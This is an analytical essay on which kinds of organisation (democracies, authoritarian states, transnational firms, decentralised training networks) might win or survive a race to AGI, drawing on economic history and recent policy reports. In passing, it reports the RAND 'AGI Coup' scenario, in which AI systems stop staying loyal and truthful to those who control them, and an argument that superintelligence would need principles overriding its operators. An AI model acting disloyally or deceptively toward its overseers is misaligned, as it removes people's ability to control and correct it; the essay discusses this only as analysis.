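# How free societies, authoritarian states, companies and decentralised groups would fare in a race to AGI

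## The contenders and what it would mean to win

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all of that work. Governments and large companies are spending heavily to reach AGI, and loose networks of contributors with no central owner are training models too. Writers disagree about which kind of organisation would reach AGI first and which would last longest afterwards. Much of this disagreement goes back to an older argument about whether free societies outlast their rivals because they are free or because they produce more.

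Who wins a race to AGI depends partly on how AGI is defined, and definitions vary. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, defines it as AI that can perform any intellectual task that humans can. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), an edited collection, finds that most definitions describe a system that does valuable tasks at or above human level, across a general range and with some autonomy. Miles Brundage, one of the contributors, forecasts that by 2027 AI will be capable of most economically valuable tasks done on a computer. That would be AGI on a loose definition but not on RAND's, so two countries using different definitions could declare victory in different years.

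### What it takes to build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. It consists mainly of a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. During training, the model makes predictions about enormous amounts of text and other data, and a program measures the errors and adjusts the parameters little by little to reduce them. This takes compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, which engineers often count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). It also takes data, skilled people, and good algorithms, the methods that determine how much ability a model gains from each operation. Kahl and Mitre add a sustainable supply of energy to this list in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*.

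Know-how crosses borders far more easily than data centres do. Rivals can gain it from published methods or by hiring engineers, and Arbel and Tokson, writing in Lawfare, call knowledge leaky for that reason. Compute also has to be concentrated, because the usual training techniques, as *Agora* (2026) explains, presume identical chips, very fast connections between them and one organisation in charge. This leaves frontier training to the few groups able to assemble such a cluster, most of which are American. According to an essay in Foreign Affairs, US firms control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about ten per cent.

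### Four kinds of contender

A governance structure determines who makes decisions in an organisation or society, and who can overrule or remove the decision-makers. The contenders fall into four kinds according to their governance structure.

A free society has competitive elections, courts independent of the ruler, free speech and private enterprise. The United States is the obvious example, and its government is directly involved in AI. President Trump's "Genesis Mission" executive order directs the Department of Energy and various science agencies to adopt AI (Long, *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives*, 2025). Switzerland has gone further in one respect, with a public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code (Mozilla, *The State of Open Source AI*, 2026).

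In an authoritarian state, nobody can vote the rulers out. A totalitarian state also seeks to control private life, belief and the economy. China is the authoritarian state nearest the frontier of AI. In 2017 its cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that American technology and defence circles noticed the plan at once.

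A transnational company answers to its owners and does business across borders. Google has an American parent, an AI laboratory headquartered in London and customers almost everywhere. It is also one of a handful of US companies, with Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, that plan to spend trillions of dollars on chips, data centres and energy, according to the essay in Foreign Affairs, and few states could match that spending.

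A decentralised group is a set of people or organisations that build AI together, with no single owner able to command or exclude the rest. The *Agora* project trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days on 330 nodes, mostly consumer graphics chips on ordinary internet connections, which joined and left during the run. Each participant held one stage of the model, so nobody ever had all of it. Another open run, *Covenant-72B* (2026), reached 72 billion parameters. But the decentralised models listed in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* used about a thousandth of the compute of centralised ones.

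In *Global Superintelligence Arms Race*, AGI researcher Ben Goertzel gave Koetsier a similar list: US government interests, the big US technology companies, China with its technology ecosystem, and open-source communities. He counts the American state and American firms as two competitors but their Chinese counterparts as one, which shows how hard it is to sort contenders into types.

The leading American laboratories are private but tied to their government. On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the president (AP, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). They promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The accord is voluntary, though Trump described it as "morally binding". In December the White House set deadlines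 of 31 December 2026 for hiring the auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The same firms advise the government, and Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia were among the 24 technology companies at the first official meeting on the Genesis Mission. They also lobby it. According to Transformer, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta (then Facebook), warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind China.

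China's best-known developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, are also private firms. But the Communist Party controls the regulators and the courts above them, and the state's policy of civil-military fusion requires commercial technology to serve the armed forces. Kahl and Mitre count this as a structural advantage over the Pentagon, where procurement is slow and officials do not get early access to the newest models. An American company that objects to its government's demands can sue, fund the other party or wait for the next election, whereas in China no court or electorate can overrule the Party.

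Companies and decentralised groups overlap. The pioneers of decentralised training that Epoch AI names, Pluralis Research, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, are all companies. Open-weight models also blur the distinction, since a company usually makes them, but anyone can download and run their trained parameters, and the company cannot recall them.

### Three meanings of winning

People who talk about a race to AGI often don't say what the prize is, and the collection by Kreps and colleagues has no single shared definition of the race. Winning might mean building AGI first, or getting the most use out of it in factories, offices, laboratories and armies. It might also mean surviving as the same kind of order, rather than merely continuing to exist.

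A country could build AGI first and still get less use from it than a rival. Kahl and Mitre split the American contest with China into five races, and the sprint to AGI is only one of them. The others are to put AI to work in national security, spread it through the economy (diffusion), supply the world's AI infrastructure, and avoid a race to the bottom on safety. They judge that the United States has a narrow lead in the sprint, with the top Chinese models only months behind, and a more precarious position in the other races. China, for example, leads the world in installing industrial robots.

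Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, considers the same five races but also counts the losses AI brings. AI systems cause accidents, people misuse them, and displaced workers may revolt, so long-run success depends on the benefit left after these losses. In an invented example, the leader gains 100 units a year from AGI and loses 40 to disruption, while a follower starts a year later, gains the same 100 and loses 20. After one year the leader has 60 and the follower nothing, but after four years both have 240, and from then on the follower is ahead.

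The result would be very different if early gains compound. This could happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI and the leader pulls further ahead each month. Whether to expect this is one of the main points in dispute. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* presents the idea that the values of whichever country leads decisively will spread around the world, but doubts that either side will gain such a lead. Arbel and Tokson go further, arguing that an AI race has no finish line unless the leader is prepared to conquer a peaceful competitor.

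Survival is a third, separate sense of winning. The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in 1957 and ceased to exist in 1991. A free society could win in both the other senses, by building AGI first and spreading it through every industry, but fail to survive as a free society because it cancelled its elections along the way. A government might nationalise a company in the week it succeeds. An autocrat might discover that the officers who run the AI no longer need him. A small democracy, on the other hand, could trail in both invention and use and still hold elections for a century, provided that nobody conquers it. Productive power matters here too, because a country that cannot make or buy the means of defence depends on the restraint of countries that can.

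### RAND's map of eight futures

Pavel and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers to develop eight illustrative scenarios for how such a contest could end. The scenarios differ in how centralised AGI development is and who gains power from it. The team chose them for the size of their impact rather than their likelihood, and assigned no probabilities.

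| | United States gains | US adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several developers in a tight race** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| **One developer leads** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing (war) |

In The New '90s, American companies build AGI while working closely with Washington. AI turns out to be much better at finding security holes than at fixing them, and the government decides to control its development directly. Rivals trail by more than a year in building AGI and by several years in applying it, perhaps because export controls deny them chips. The United States chooses who may share the benefits.

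Authoritarian Advantage assumes that AGI suits centralised rule. Automated surveillance lets rulers identify dissidents precisely, robots replace low-skilled workers, and an AI adviser solves what political economists call the dictator's dilemma, that subordinates tell a ruler what he wants to hear. Meanwhile unemployment, disinformation and unrest weaken the United States. All this depends on machines that stay loyal and truthful to the ruler, and nothing in the structure of a dictatorship makes such machines easier to build. The AGI Coup, in the next column of the table, depends on the machines not staying loyal and truthful.

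The Wild Frontier does not assume that AGI is expensive. Chips spread, thieves steal model weights or developers publish them, and many states, firms and private groups end up with AGI. Governments of every type lose influence. Decentralised development matters most in this future, which requires costs to fall far below what the large companies now plan to spend.

Pavel and colleagues think the degree of centralisation is perhaps the most crucial factor. It depends partly on engineering, since high costs favour a few large developers, and partly on policy, since governments can restrict chips. Their other axis tracks national power, so it leaves out survival in the sense used here. The New '90s counts as an American gain even though a government in direct control of AGI would differ from the one voters now know; Pavel and colleagues assume arrangements that keep it properly governed. Cold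 War 2 counts as a gain for adversaries, although the two powers end up with roughly equal AGI, because the United States loses its lead. The axis also has no column for companies.

### Freedom, production, or one through the other

Freedom here means the liberties and checks on power that define a free society. Production means the capacity to make the chips, electricity, data centres, models, goods and weapons that the contest depends on. Freedom may decide the contest in its own right, because free countries correct their mistakes and keep their allies, and so outlast an unfree rival of equal output. Production may decide it instead, in which case a free country with too few power stations would lose like any other. Or freedom may matter only because it raises production. In that case, if machines come to do most of the work, the freedom of workers and inventors could stop adding to output,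 and a free society could lose its advantage while remaining just as free.

The United States is the freer of the two leading countries and has about seven times the compute of the other, so an American victory would fit all three answers equally well. The informative cases are those in which the freer side produces less, and most of them are in the past.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for the free world in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He argues that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, so democracies must lead by a healthy margin. Those who think production matters most can cite an essay in Foreign Affairs that ranks compute above the models themselves as America's most significant advantage. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams*, fears that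 AI will take away what made democracies strong: the need for willing soldiers and educated workers, and a better grasp of information than autocrats had. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that companies with shareholders around the world build AGI within rules set by governments. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) argues that the eventual winner may be a network of independent contributors rather than a state.

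A bleaker view is that the race works against freedom whoever wins. The usual argument for racing is that superintelligence would give a government a decisive advantage over other states. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that it would then also shift the balance of power inside the country. Free societies rely on soldiers who refuse illegal orders, and a superintelligence would likewise need principles that override its operators' instructions, yet a race would produce it through an unaccountable process. The argument is weaker if no government gets a decisive lead. But a system that gives a state only a slight edge over a rival with its own laboratories could still give it an enormous one over courts, newspapers and opposition parties, which have none.

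## The case that free societies win because freedom produces more

People who expect free societies to win often argue that free prices, open criticism, many independent sources of money and secure rights lead a country to invent more and waste less than one where a single authority decides. They expect the more inventive country to build better AI too. This argument depends on the four mechanisms working for AI as they have for other technologies, whether or not liberty is also good in itself.

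### Scattered knowledge

In the 1930s the economist Oskar Lange argued that a planning board with enough information could direct a whole economy efficiently. Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He accepted that a planner who had all the information could work out the best use of every resource by pure logic, but nobody has it all. One person knows that a machine is idle, another that a ship is about to sail half empty, and such knowledge may be useless by next week. Statistics cannot give a planner this knowledge, because statisticians have to group together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences often matter. Hayek concluded that decisions have to be left to the people on the spot.

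That person still needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and prices provide it. In Hayek's example, if a source of tin disappears or somebody finds a new use for the metal, its price rises. Users all over the world then economise on tin or switch to substitutes without anyone ordering them to, although hardly any of them know what happened.

Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts might be best placed to command scientific knowledge. Training a frontier model draws mostly on scientific and engineering knowledge, so a central authority is at less of a disadvantage there than in deciding which hospitals and factories should use the model, and for what. His argument is therefore stronger for the spread of AI through the economy than for the race to build AGI.

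AI may also weaken the argument at its root. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI can turn much of what only the person on the spot used to know into data that a headquarters can copy and analyse. In their model a headquarters oversees N local units but can process information about only K of them. Coordination by the headquarters makes a local manager's extra effort λ times as productive, and α is the share of that effort's value that the manager could realise alone. Central ownership is then certain to produce more whenever

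λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Suppose there are 100 units, α is 0.2 and the headquarters can handle only ten units. Coordination would have to make effort more than 12 times as productive to guarantee that central ownership wins. If AI lets the headquarters handle all 100, coordination would need to make effort just over 1.2 times as productive.

This is a model of companies, and much of the early evidence for it comes from retailers such as Walmart, whose head office has used sales data from every shop since the late 1980s to decide what each one stocks. But Walmart can judge its plans against its competitors' prices and profits, a check that a national planner lacks. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also grant that local decisions may keep their advantage in times of turbulence, innovation or uncertainty, conditions that fit a race to AGI. AI would help planners most where the technology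 is already familiar. It could also centralise free societies. The economist Daron Acemoglu points out in the Khaleej Times column *Would AI-enabled communism work?* that Google and Microsoft are in the business of centralising information.

### Errors that nobody reports

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that even a well-meaning dictator mostly couldn't know whether his policies were working. An authoritarian government has to discourage criticism, so complaints do not easily reach the ruler. Rebuilding a whole society makes this worse, because it hurts many people for a long time, and a planner who ignores their unreasonable objections will ignore the reasonable ones too. Popper preferred to change one institution at a time, watch the effects and adjust. In his view, anyone who opens a new shop is running a small social experiment.

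He also thought that authoritarians choose people badly because they favour those who obey. The United States Studies Centre's *The writer who warned against rising authoritarianism* quotes his line that such a ruler "is bound to select mediocrities". This matters for Hayek's concession, because a state can rely on well-chosen experts only if somebody chooses them well.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper valued open societies mainly for individual freedom and for their ability to correct themselves peacefully, and saw prosperity as an added benefit. Anyone who uses his argument to predict an economic victory is applying it to something he thought secondary.

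Dictatorships can correct mistakes as well. Popper's example is Lenin, who brought back money, markets and some private enterprise after war communism had wrecked the Russian economy. He changed course only after the breakdown, so a free society's advantage is that it notices mistakes sooner. A rocket that explodes on the launch pad gives engineers the same information in a dictatorship as in a democracy, and so does a training run that produces a poor model. Popper's mechanism matters more for errors that engineers can't see directly, such as subsidies that go to the wrong firms or a dangerous system that officials would rather not hear about.

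### Many funders, and somewhere else to go

The third mechanism is that untried ideas have more possible funders in a free society. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian at Oxford, explains it in the McKinsey interview *What the history of progress and innovation tells us about disruption*. A Soviet aircraft engineer could ask the army for money and then perhaps a few other bodies, and if they all refused, the project ended. In the United States, the investment firm Bessemer turned down Google in 1999, but other investors backed it.

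An inventor with a good but strange idea is more likely to get money where there are many funders to try. If each funder independently has a one-in-ten chance of backing the idea, an inventor with three funders to try has a 27 per cent chance of getting money, and one with fifty has a chance of over 99 per cent. Real funders follow fashion, so fifty of them may make far fewer than fifty independent judgements, and they also back a great many failures. The advantage is weakest for projects that cost billions, because few investors can afford to back one, so the argument applies better to new methods and start-ups than to the largest training runs.

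People, like projects, need alternatives. When Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in France, the Huguenots took their skills to England, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the German states. Frey thinks Europe gained from being divided into many countries because thinkers could flee from one ruler to another, as Locke and Voltaire did. Something similar happens in AI, where Chinese researchers make up a significant share of the leading American teams (Guo and Xu, 2026, *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution*).

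Investors also want to know that the state will not take over what they have built. *Freedom and the Future*, a review of Frey's *How Progress Ends* (2025) in the Claremont Review of Books, gives reasons to doubt this in China. More than 70 per cent of private companies there now have Communist Party cells, and the Party has bought "golden shares" in Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. A founder in that position has to spend time and money on political allies. A free country can also lose its advantage in talent if it stops admitting foreigners. According to the review, Frey thinks immigration quotas, like tariffs, slow progress everywhere.

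### Frey's theory of catching up and stalling

These mechanisms don't explain why the Soviet Union and China both grew fast for decades without being free. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, an article for the International Monetary Fund, explains their growth by arguing that centralised bureaucracies are good at exploiting existing technology, while decentralised systems are better at going beyond it.

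Planners in a country that is catching up can copy foreign designs, set targets and compare each factory with one abroad that already does the job. At the frontier, nobody knows which design will succeed, so planners have nothing to compare against, and progress depends on many people trying different things. By then, the ministries, banks and large firms that managed the catching up have become powerful, and they tend to keep newcomers out.

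A follower can look like a future winner because copying lets it grow faster than the leader at first. Suppose a leader advances 10 points a year. A follower starts 40 points behind, invents nothing, and each year copies enough to make up half the gap at the start of that year. In the first year it gains 20 points, twice as many as the leader. But the gap shrinks from 40 to 30, then to 25 and 22.5, and settles at 20, where copying adds 10 points a year, the same as the leader's advance. If the follower also invents 4 points a year, the gap settles at 12. To close the gap fully, the follower must invent as much as the leader, and to pull ahead it must invent more.

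The stall Frey describes is harsher than this, because the Soviet economy stagnated as well as failing to catch up. Khrushchev tried to build a Soviet Silicon Valley at Zelenograd, on the edge of Moscow. Silicon Valley's inventors moved between start-ups that ran many experiments at once, whereas officials in Moscow directed all the work at Zelenograd. Frey says the country had enough scientific talent but lacked institutions that let people explore. The Claremont reviewer doubts even the earlier Soviet growth, because the figures are mostly Party claims. If he is right, centralised systems are worse at catching up than Frey supposes.

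Japan is Frey's most detailed example. Its firms could own stakes in their suppliers, which American antitrust law discouraged, and they used these ties to coordinate production. By 1980 Japanese car workers were 17 per cent more productive than American ones, and Ford and General Motors were reporting steep losses. The economist Edwin Mansfield found that about two-thirds of Japanese research and development went into improving processes, while American firms concentrated on new products. The Walkman and the video recorder became global successes after Japanese engineers refined existing technology to make it cheaper and more durable. Then the frontier moved from hardware to software, and the business groups that had sped up refinement crowded out new firms. American regulators had meanwhile pushed IBM to sell its software separately from its machines and had broken up the telephone monopoly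 AT&T, which left room for companies such as Microsoft.

Frey's theory is about how widely a country spreads economic decisions, which is different from political liberty. Japan was a democracy throughout, and so were France and Italy, whose planners and state-owned firms Frey also blames for slow adaptation to computers. An authoritarian state can loosen its control of the economy, as China did when urban private employment rose from 11 million to 79 million between 1992 and 2007. A free country can also let its economy become rigid. Frey warns that this is happening in the United States, through non-compete clauses that stop engineers from joining or founding rival firms, and through the dominance of a few companies. By his figures, Nvidia made about 92 per cent of the specialised chips for training language models in 2025.

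Frey's economics supports a prediction about authoritarian states only if we also assume that rulers who cannot be voted out will eventually take back control of the economy. Frey thinks this is happening in China. Licences, credit and contracts increasingly go to politically reliable firms, and officials who chase patent counts have filled the registers with low-value filings. On this account, China closed much of the gap while its rulers were loosening control and will stall as they tighten it.

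Frey's argument about AI has held up less well than his history. He argued that scale alone was not producing intelligence, because language models had grown 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024 and still scored only about 5 per cent on ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. Later models have scored far higher.

### Have industrial revolutions needed democracy?

Guo and Xu go further than Frey, writing that no industrial revolution has ever begun outside advanced democratic capitalism, and they expect AI to follow the pattern. A state that commands courts, banks and universities can concentrate resources and produce an isolated success such as Sputnik or DeepSeek. An industrial revolution needs a long series of inventions that build on one another, which requires enforceable contracts, investors willing to take risks, and customers. Guo and Xu stress customers most. High American wages give firms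 a reason to automate, while China suffers from weak demand, falling prices and too much industrial capacity, problems that AI would not solve.

The historical claim rests on very few cases, and they fit it loosely. Britain had secure property and strong courts when the first industrial revolution began there, but only a small minority of men could vote. Imperial Germany was among the leaders of the second, and its chancellor answered to the emperor. These cases are better evidence for property rights and markets than for democracy, although economists have also tried to measure democracy's effect on growth statistically. China's lead in industrial robots also casts some doubt on the point about demand. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding questions how much the birthplace of an industrial revolution matters, arguing in Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal* that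 diffusion across many industries may matter more in the long run than the breakthroughs themselves.

### From a theory to a policy

The political version of this view is that democracies lead in AI and must keep their lead. Anthropic, one of the leading American laboratories, sets it out in full in *2028* (2026). It argues that the political systems where the strongest AI is built will shape the rules for its use. Dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI could remove that limit. The company expects transformative AI by 2028 and describes two scenarios for the contest by then.

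In one scenario, the United States has tightened its controls on chip exports and obstructed distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China doesn't match the American releases of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the time to set the rules. In the other scenario, the loopholes stay open. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries because they are cheap and good enough.

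Anthropic also argues that a large lead would help safety, because laboratories in a close race face pressure to release models without proper testing, and because Beijing would be easier to engage on safety if the lead were large. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, argues similarly in GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan* that the United States should build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first.

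One passage in Anthropic's paper fits badly with the theory behind it. Anthropic attributes the lead in compute to innovation by companies in democracies and to export controls, and writes that without the controls China would have had everything it needed to match or surpass American AI. It also calls the talent in Chinese laboratories world-class. If this is right, a lack of chips, rather than their political system, is holding Chinese developers back. Defenders of the free-society view can answer that the chips support their case, because companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan developed the technology, and China has not matched it despite huge state investment that began years before the controls.

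Anthropic asks Washington to restrict its Chinese competitors' access to chips, act against the copying of models like its own, and promote American AI abroad. These policies would all help its business, whether or not they helped democracy.

Critics say that much of the industry has promoted the race out of self-interest. Transformer reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration in 2025 and the next day bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America must win "the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Soon after publishing Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. The Chinese threat is also useful to lobbyists because it can support very different policies. The investor Marc Andreessen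 used it to argue against safety regulation, whereas Anthropic uses it to argue for tighter export controls and more time to work on safety. Transformer accepts that some people who make the argument sincerely believe it, and their motives do not determine whether it is true.

### What would count against the view

The clearest evidence against the view would be an authoritarian state that reached the frontier of AI and kept advancing it. Matching the best American model would not be enough, since Frey's theory already allows authoritarian states to catch up, and Guo and Xu would treat a single success as another Sputnik. Chinese laboratories would have to be first repeatedly with important new methods or abilities, while American laboratories copied them. If they failed to do this while China had only a fraction of America's compute, that would be weak evidence for the view, because a shortage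 of chips would produce the same lag.

Who made the breakthrough would matter too. Frey names DeepSeek as the kind of firm that innovates most, because it lacked strong political connections. If a company like that took the lead, Guo and Xu would be wrong, but Frey could reply that China had left enough economic freedom for his theory to work. A breakthrough from a project that a ministry had planned from the start would contradict him directly.

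The theory also doesn't predict when growth will stall. The Soviet economy grew for decades before it stalled, and a state whose economy will stall in 2045 could still build AGI in 2030.

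## The case that authoritarian states can match or beat them

An authoritarian state might avoid the stall that Frey predicts if its rulers kept political power but left scientists and entrepreneurs enough freedom to keep inventing. The political scientist Jennifer Lind thinks China has done this. She calls the method "smart authoritarianism" and describes it in her book *Autocracy 2.0* and in Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025). Those who expect authoritarian states to do well in AI also point to the resources such states can direct at a single goal, their security services' data and money, and the possibility that AI will make central planning work.

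### The king's dilemma

The political scientist Samuel Huntington described the "king's dilemma", in which a ruler who keeps tight control holds back innovation and growth, while one who loosens it may free the people who will overthrow him. In the 1990s many observers expected this dilemma to stop China's growth at a middling level of income. Autocrats spend heavily on jobs for their supporters, corrupt officials steal money meant for schools and research, and investors fear the ruler will seize their firms.

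Lind argues that the Communist Party found a way between the two. It kept the economy stable enough to reassure investors, spent heavily on education, and let students and scientists join research networks abroad. It used foreign investment to acquire technology. It also tolerated private companies, commercial media and increasingly good universities, all under Party oversight. In Lind's view, these limited freedoms let ideas spread and help the Party find out about social problems before they become dangerous.

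Censorship became subtler too. Censors can use "friction", which makes a website slow or awkward to reach, or "flooding", which buries unwelcome news under other material. Few people notice friction, whereas an outright ban can backfire. When China blocked Instagram during the Hong Kong protests of 2014, users installed software to get around the block and then came across other forbidden material. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, cite an estimate that the Chinese government flooded social media with about 448 million fabricated posts a year in the mid-2010s, mostly to change the subject. Chinese censors removed posts that might bring people together to protest but left much criticism of the government online, so Beijing could still read the complaints.

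Lind's main evidence is what China has achieved. In 2025 it entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index, ahead of Germany, France and Japan, and its companies are competitive or dominant in electric vehicles, clean energy, telecommunications and commercial drones. The index is weak evidence by itself because it counts patents, and Frey says Chinese officials inflate patent numbers. The cars and drones are better evidence because foreign customers choose to buy them.

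These controls still burden researchers. In 2013 Peking University charged $1.50 a month for unlimited use of the domestic internet and $14.50 for the worldwide one. Karpa and colleagues also expect surveillance to make scientists less creative. They cite psychological experiments in which people lost interest in a task when they thought somebody was watching to judge or control them, and gained interest when they thought the watcher wanted to help. People under evaluation also tend to take the quickest known route to an answer. That could speed up routine research and make breakthroughs rarer, though findings from laboratory tasks may not apply to a national research system.

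A bigger weakness is that nothing binds the Party to keep tolerating what it tolerates now. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, largely disappeared from public view for about three months after he criticised financial regulators in 2020. Founders like him depend on the Party continuing to find their freedom useful.

### Mobilisation, and the competition inside it

An American company building a data centre has to persuade lenders, landowners, an electricity company and customers, most of them private and any of whom can refuse. In China the state owns the largest banks, the urban land and the main power grids, and it buys a great deal of technology. The Strategist's *Authoritarian countries’ AI advantage* describes the Chinese state as policymaker, supplier, customer and investor in AI at once.

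Beijing usually names a technology as a priority, as it did with AI in 2017, and leaves much of the work to provinces and cities. Economists have long argued that local officials compete for promotion by producing growth, which gives them a reason to attract firms in the favoured industry with land, loans and government contracts. Many cities want their own leading firm, so the country ends up with many firms competing for the same customers. In May 2024, after DeepSeek released a cheap model, Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97 per cent and Baidu made two of its models free.

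China has more than 300 prefectures, the level of government below the province, and a founder rejected by one city can try another. This partly answers the argument that only a free society offers an inventor many possible funders. But the cities take their priorities from the same national plan, so every city may reject a founder whose idea doesn't fit it.

Mobilisation also wastes money. Suppose twenty cities each spend $1 billion on a chip designer and one of the twenty firms succeeds. Private investors would ask whether that firm was worth $20 billion, but a government that thinks it will lose a war without chips may not care. So mobilisation works best for a goal that officials can name in advance and value far above its cost. It suits power stations and chip factories better than a training method nobody has thought of yet. Lind reports critics' complaints that Chinese firms suffer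 from "involution", competition so fierce that profits shrink for everyone, and that innovation has yet to raise productivity. Thin profits also leave firms with less money for research.

DeepSeek supports Lind's account better than the case for planning. It grew out of a private hedge fund that the Party tolerated, and China's universities trained many of its engineers.

The United Arab Emirates has mobilised on a smaller scale. In 2017 it became the first country to appoint a minister for AI. A state-funded institute built Falcon, a language model that in 2023 matched or beat models from Meta and Google's parent company on several measures. The country's main AI company, G42, is chaired by the national security adviser and has money from the sovereign wealth fund. Emirati firms could also train models on anonymised hospital records. But Falcon soon fell well behind the frontier, and the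 country bought its computing equipment abroad, including through a $100 million deal with the American start-up Cerebras. Money and political will got the Emirates close to the frontier quickly, but at a time when models were cheaper to train.

### Police data and police money

Authoritarian states watch their people closely, which produces data. A company that analyses street video for the police can use what it learns to build products for shops. If this happens on a large scale, repression might speed up AI research, although most theories predict the opposite.

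Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tested the idea on China's facial-recognition industry. They identified 7,837 firms and searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those awarded to these firms. To measure innovation, they counted the new software and major upgrades that firms must register with a ministry. They used a neural network to sort these products by whether they were for government or commercial customers.

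Beraja and colleagues compared only firms that had won police contracts, because these firms are older and have more capital than firms without them. They called a contract data-rich if the police force was in a prefecture with more surveillance cameras per head than the median, and data-scarce otherwise. The first police contract was data-rich for 387 firms and data-scarce for 532. Both groups gained money, prestige and official contacts, so a difference between them should come mostly from the data.

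Three years after receiving a contract, firms with data-rich contracts had released about 1.9 more commercial products than firms with data-scarce ones, a gain of 20.2 per cent on their earlier output. They had also released 2.9 more products for government, a gain of 51.9 per cent. The two groups' output had not been diverging before the contracts. The results held when the economists excluded Beijing and Shanghai, where political connections matter most, and when they excluded contracts in a firm's home province.

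In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues asked whether repression and innovation reinforce each other. They used news reports to identify 9,267 episodes of unrest (protests, demands and threats) in China between 2014 and 2020. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), the police bought 0.20 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the following quarter.

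Something else, such as rapid local growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the economists used the weather to check. On a day when people elsewhere in China are protesting, a thunderstorm can change the chance of a protest in a particular city, but it is unlikely to affect police budgets some months later in any other way. Using only the unrest that weather could predict, they found a larger effect, about 0.35 to 0.38.

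The software also seems to have reduced unrest. Weather that usually brings unrest brought less of it where the police had already bought more AI. One standard deviation more AI cut the effect of the weather by a quarter, and AI together with cameras cut it by half. Cameras alone did not reduce it, and neither did AI bought by other bodies, such as banks, hospitals and schools. The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and in the basic version of the analysis it is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level.

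Firms gained from this demand too. In the two years after a first police contract that followed unrest, a firm produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 per cent, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Firms without contracts suffered no detectable harm. Beraja and colleagues suggest that this demand could ease distrust between ruler and inventor, because an autocrat who needs the technology to stay in power has a reason not to rob the people who make it. They see parallels in Soviet aerospace and imperial Germany's chemical industry.

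The two studies are good evidence that an autocracy can innovate because of its repression, at least in an industry whose products the state buys for that purpose. They are weaker evidence about AGI because they count products, and Beraja and colleagues accept that these are mostly small improvements on existing technology, which Frey expects centralised systems to be good at. In the 2021 working-paper version of *Data-intensive innovation and the State*, they also modelled the economy as a whole and concluded that a surveillance state's demand for AI may raise growth by accident, while distorting innovation and drawing resources away from other work, which could include language models.

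Facial recognition is also an unusually favourable case, because the state owns the best data. Frontier language models learn mainly from text and code, and street cameras collect very little of either. In 2021 Karpa and colleagues thought that China might lead if large datasets proved decisive, but that the United States might stay ahead if there was another breakthrough. They also noted that the Chinese state shares data unevenly. Security agencies cooperate with technology firms because they want better surveillance, but local governments have nothing to gain from giving data to researchers in robotics, speech recognition or self-driving cars, and fear getting into trouble if they do. Free societies also hold useful public data. Britain's National Health Service, for example, signed a contract with Amazon for AI medical services.

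### Can AI do the planner's work?

People have hoped before that computers would overcome Hayek's objection to central planning. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* describes how Victor Glushkov proposed a national computer network to the Soviet leadership in 1962. The network would have cost more than a trillion dollars in today's money, and the government never built it. In 2016 Jack Ma predicted that access to data would make the planned economy "increasingly big".

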